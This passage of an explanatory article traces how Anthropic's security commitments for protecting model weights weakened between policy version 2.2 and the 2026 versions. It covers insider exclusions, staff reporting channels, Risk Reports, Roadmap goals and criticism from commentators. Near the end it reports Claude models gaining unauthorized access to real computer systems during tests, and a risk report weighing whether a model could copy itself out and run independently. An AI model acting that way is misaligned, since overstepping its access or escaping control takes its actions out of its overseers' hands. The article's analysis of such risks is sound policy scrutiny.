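The yearly outside review that Anthropic promised in version 2.2 was to cover only procedures, so it would not resolve any of these questions. A company could pass with poor security if it had followed the required approval process. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports, but by then version 2.2 was no longer in force.

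Employees who know the systems are better placed to notice a violation. Under version 2.2, they could report one anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was one of the two people who decided that the company had met the standard. If a report concerned that officer's own conduct, Anthropic was to have a way to pass it to the board. The company also promised to protect staff from retaliation for reporting, and to periodically publish information about the possible violations they reported.

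A lack of known complaints can't reassure outsiders unless they know how well Anthropic's reporting system works. AIWI, a group concerned with whistleblowing at AI companies, has asked whether Anthropic will publish data on how staff use the system and what comes of it. It recommends that companies track the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, how often people suffer retaliation, and how satisfied they are with the process. If most reports are anonymous, for example, staff may not trust the company to protect them.

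Anthropic could also settle the argument about insiders itself, since its own officers had the final say on ambiguous wording. Habryka suggested clarifying the text, preferably with an explicit exception for major cloud companies. Failing that, he suggested a different word for the people Anthropic wanted to exclude, or at least a definition of "insider".

Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version. He also said that making the policy this detailed was probably a mistake, because nobody can be confident in advance which measures will reduce risk the most. Anthropic replaced the whole policy three months later.

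## Does the standard still bind Anthropic under the 2026 policy?

The standard now binds Anthropic only weakly. Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they were. But since version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, it no longer has to stop training, hold back a model or delete weights if it falls short of the Security Standard. It has also moved the goal of being highly protected against most attackers into other documents, which it can revise without amending the policy.

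### What remains of the standard

| Question | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What must Anthropic achieve? | High protection against most attackers | Protections at least as robust as its existing ASL-3 measures |
| Where does it list the attackers? | In the policy | In a Risk Report |
| How does it account for its security? | A Safeguards Report covering four criteria | A Risk Report describing the measures and how well they work |
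| How often? | Before release, then at least once a year | Every three to six months |
| What if security falls short? | Interim measures or deletion, and no training of equally capable models | No fixed consequence at this level |
| Must it protect weights from states? | Yes, for models that dramatically speed up AI research | No, but it recommends this to the whole industry |

In versions 3.0 and 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic wrote that it "will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" for models that could significantly help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic names several of the deployment measures it will maintain, including classifiers and bug bounties, but describes the measures that protect the model weights only as "a number of noteworthy security controls".

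Under version 2.2, the test was whether attackers could steal the weights. Now it is whether the defenses are as good as before. If criminals find better ways to break in while Anthropic's controls stay the same, Anthropic can keep its promise even though the weights are less safe. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic still calls high protection against most attackers its goal, and hopes and expects its measures to achieve it. But it also wrote that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

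That is honest, since nobody can guarantee security against methods that don't exist yet. Version 2.2 didn't require a guarantee either, but it required Anthropic to act if its protection was no longer good enough.

Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether Anthropic has broken the new promise. The policy links to the May 2025 announcement to describe the ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic never published the full list of controls it had then.

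It is a little unclear whether the promise is a commitment or only a plan. It appears in a column headed "our plan as a company", which, according to a footnote, summarizes commitments made elsewhere. The closest match is in the Roadmap, where Anthropic says it "plans" to maintain the protections. But Anthropic also says there that they "will be" at least as rigorous as today's, and that wording is hard to read as a mere aspiration.

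Anthropic also dropped AI R&D-4, the threshold that required ASL-3 security for models able to do a junior researcher's work. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Version 3.0 has no equivalent threshold, so the promise to maintain ASL-3 security now depends on a model's usefulness for weapons.

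### Attackers and insiders

The 2026 policy no longer lists the attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand. That list is now in an appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which keeps the main exclusions: state programs that target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with similar abilities, and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic also put all its existing models under the new policy, including those released under earlier versions.

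A second appendix describes the scope differently. Anthropic wrote there that its program protects against most non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders", but didn't mention the untargeted state campaigns that version 2.2 had covered. The two appendices also exclude different insiders. One excludes sophisticated insiders or those with persistent access, while the other repeats the broader May 2025 definition, which includes anyone who can request temporary access. Neither makes clear whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders, although Holden Karnofsky had said he would push for a clarification in the next version.

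In May 2025, Anthropic argued that the threats did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, it gave a new reason for leaving out both these insiders and advanced state attackers, writing that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons can be true, but the second is about what Anthropic is able to do, so it lends some support to Ryan Greenblatt's suspicion that the company changed the footnote because it could not meet the old one. It isn't proof, because the old footnote required Anthropic to deal with most insider risk, not to stop every insider with access.

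### What happens if security falls short

Anthropic has retained some promises to delay development, but they apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. A model like Claude Opus 4, which was placed under ASL-3 because of its knowledge of biology, is far below that level.

For highly capable models, Anthropic would delay in two situations:

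- It is clearly ahead of every competitor and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- All competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic's are worse. One careless competitor is enough to release it from this promise.

A third promise could apply to ordinary ASL-3 security. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything. For example, if a competitor found an inexpensive way to let researchers work without accessing the weights, Anthropic would have to try to do the same.

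Since version 3.1, Anthropic has also said it may pause in other circumstances, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can therefore still stop a release over poor security, but the policy does not require them to.

The main rule for individual controls is that once Anthropic has described a measure in a Risk Report, it must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy changes. If it raised the limit on outgoing data tenfold to speed up its work, for example, it would have to make a strong attempt to avoid significantly increasing the risk, perhaps by tightening another control. It would normally disclose the change in the next report, but that could be six months later, and Anthropic could redact the details.

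Version 3.0 gives staff better ways to report possible violations. Anthropic must offer them more than one person to report to, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and must update the board on these reports every quarter. But version 3.0 also has fewer fixed security requirements, so a serious weakness that an employee finds may no longer count as a violation.

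### The yearly re-approval

Version 2.2 of the policy would have required Anthropic to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards by 22 May 2026, but version 3.0 has no yearly re-approval rule.

Anthropic's public log of policy updates runs to 26 May 2026, which is after the due date, and lists no re-approval. The company may have done one internally, but it was no longer required to.

The Risk Reports partly replace the old reviews. They come out more often than those reviews would have, and the public can read most of them. But the two company officers now approve an assessment of overall risk, whereas the old review assessed whether the safeguards were still good enough. A Risk Report could conclude that the danger is low because few people would attempt an attack, even if the weights were easier to steal than before.

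### The security goals

Anthropic must maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap and report its progress, but the goals in it are "not hard commitments". It may change them, and only promises to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it. In October 2026, two of the goals concerned protection of the weights:

- **Better security across the board, by 1 July 2027.** Anthropic has a list of improvements and aims to complete "a strong majority" of them. In October, it extended the goal to data centers and computing platforms.
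- **Records of all critical AI development work, by 1 January 2027.** AI systems would search these records for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders, both human and AI.

Anthropic has met a third goal, to launch "moonshot" research into unprecedented levels of security. In February, it listed seven candidate projects and promised to start one to three by April. On 2 April, it announced two projects, a small-scale test of research under extreme security and a system for checking which weights produced an answer. The second had not been on the list.

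Three of the candidates Anthropic left out of its Roadmap were aimed largely at insiders: continuous vetting of people in high-risk jobs, software that learns how staff normally behave and flags anything unusual, and the pilot of managed interfaces. Another was to identify Anthropic's most valuable research secrets and give them extra protection. The company had made a firm commitment on this subject in 2023. Anthropic may be doing some of this work outside the Roadmap.

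Anthropic assesses its own progress, and in October it judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the first project, despite the lack of focus on physical security. That judgment is defensible, because the goal with a deadline was only an inventory of what such an environment would need and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Both projects are finished, so the Roadmap has no moonshot goal with a deadline.

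The timing of the remaining goals is a concern. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the target for its broadest security goal is July 2027, even after it postponed moonshot work in May to speed that goal up.

### What it recommends to the industry

Anthropic now presents its most demanding security measures as recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone. For models that can automate research, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the fourth of five levels in RAND's report on model weights. This level of security should make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic recommends the same level for models that could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons.

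The recommendations for automated research also cover the insiders that Anthropic excluded from the ASL-3 standard in 2025. Under them, developers should ensure that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, can't do much more to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic's own plan for the automated research threshold contains no security level, only measures such as the moonshot projects, better records and more testing.

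The recommendation for the lower weapons threshold is weaker than ASL-3. It mentions only "precautions against opportunistic theft", which is close to how Anthropic describes ASL-2. A developer would still need a strong argument that theft won't make individuals or small teams significantly more dangerous, and that might require more than Anthropic's example of central control over outside applications and software updates.

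Anthropic's June 2026 proposals for AI legislation count the unauthorized removal of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's own policy has no specific rule about telling the public if someone steals the weights.

### Theft in the Risk Reports

The February report describes ten security measures. One that Anthropic had not singled out before rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even if the request uses valid credentials. Anthropic also treats weight security as a defense against its own models. The report considers whether a model could copy itself out and operate independently, and in April 2026 Anthropic listed weight security among the measures that could block a misaligned model.

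By August, hacking ability had become a larger concern. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says it drove more of the report's changes than anything else, including changes to the appendix on weight security, even though the policy has no threshold for it. In the incidents behind Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests without the usual cyber safeguards. The models themselves were not stolen. But if thieves get similar help, controls that were strong enough in May 2025 may no longer be, and a promise to maintain existing protections handles that case badly.

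The August report also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic has no plans to release. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Theft is the main way outsiders could get hold of such a model. Its knowledge of biology presumably brings it under ASL-3 protection, but its research ability alone would not.

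A failure in Anthropic's deployment safeguards shows the limits of relying on the company's own account. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could use. The February Risk Report, published during this period, described the classifiers as a safeguard. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but a gap in its security controls could go unnoticed in the same way.

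### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy, and what critics say

Anthropic was positive about ASL-3 itself, and wrote that it had introduced the safeguards on its own "at reasonable costs". It also said the policy had led it to build stronger protections, though the example it gave was its classifiers, not its security measures.

Anthropic's doubts were about the higher safety levels. It argued that one company might be unable to meet them without help, and that pausing while others continued could let the least careful developers set the pace. It also found that tests rarely showed clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for collective action. Governments, it found, had moved slowly. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 so that it was easy to satisfy, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

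Its main evidence on security was RAND's judgment that SL5, the highest security level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible". That is a good reason not to promise SL5, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't commit to SL4, the level it recommends. Nor is it a reason to loosen ASL-3, which Anthropic had just called feasible.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concluded that the company had "almost no meaningful commitments" left on releasing models. He wrote that it promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. He saw more value in the regular Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the veto points for major advances in ability. One such check requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because other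 companies' models are already dangerous.

Critics would also find it harder to show a breach on weight security under version 3.4. Oliver Habryka could argue from the wording of version 2.2 that Anthropic was in breach. Now he would have to show that the controls are weaker than they were in May 2025, and only Anthropic and its partners know exactly what controls were in place then.
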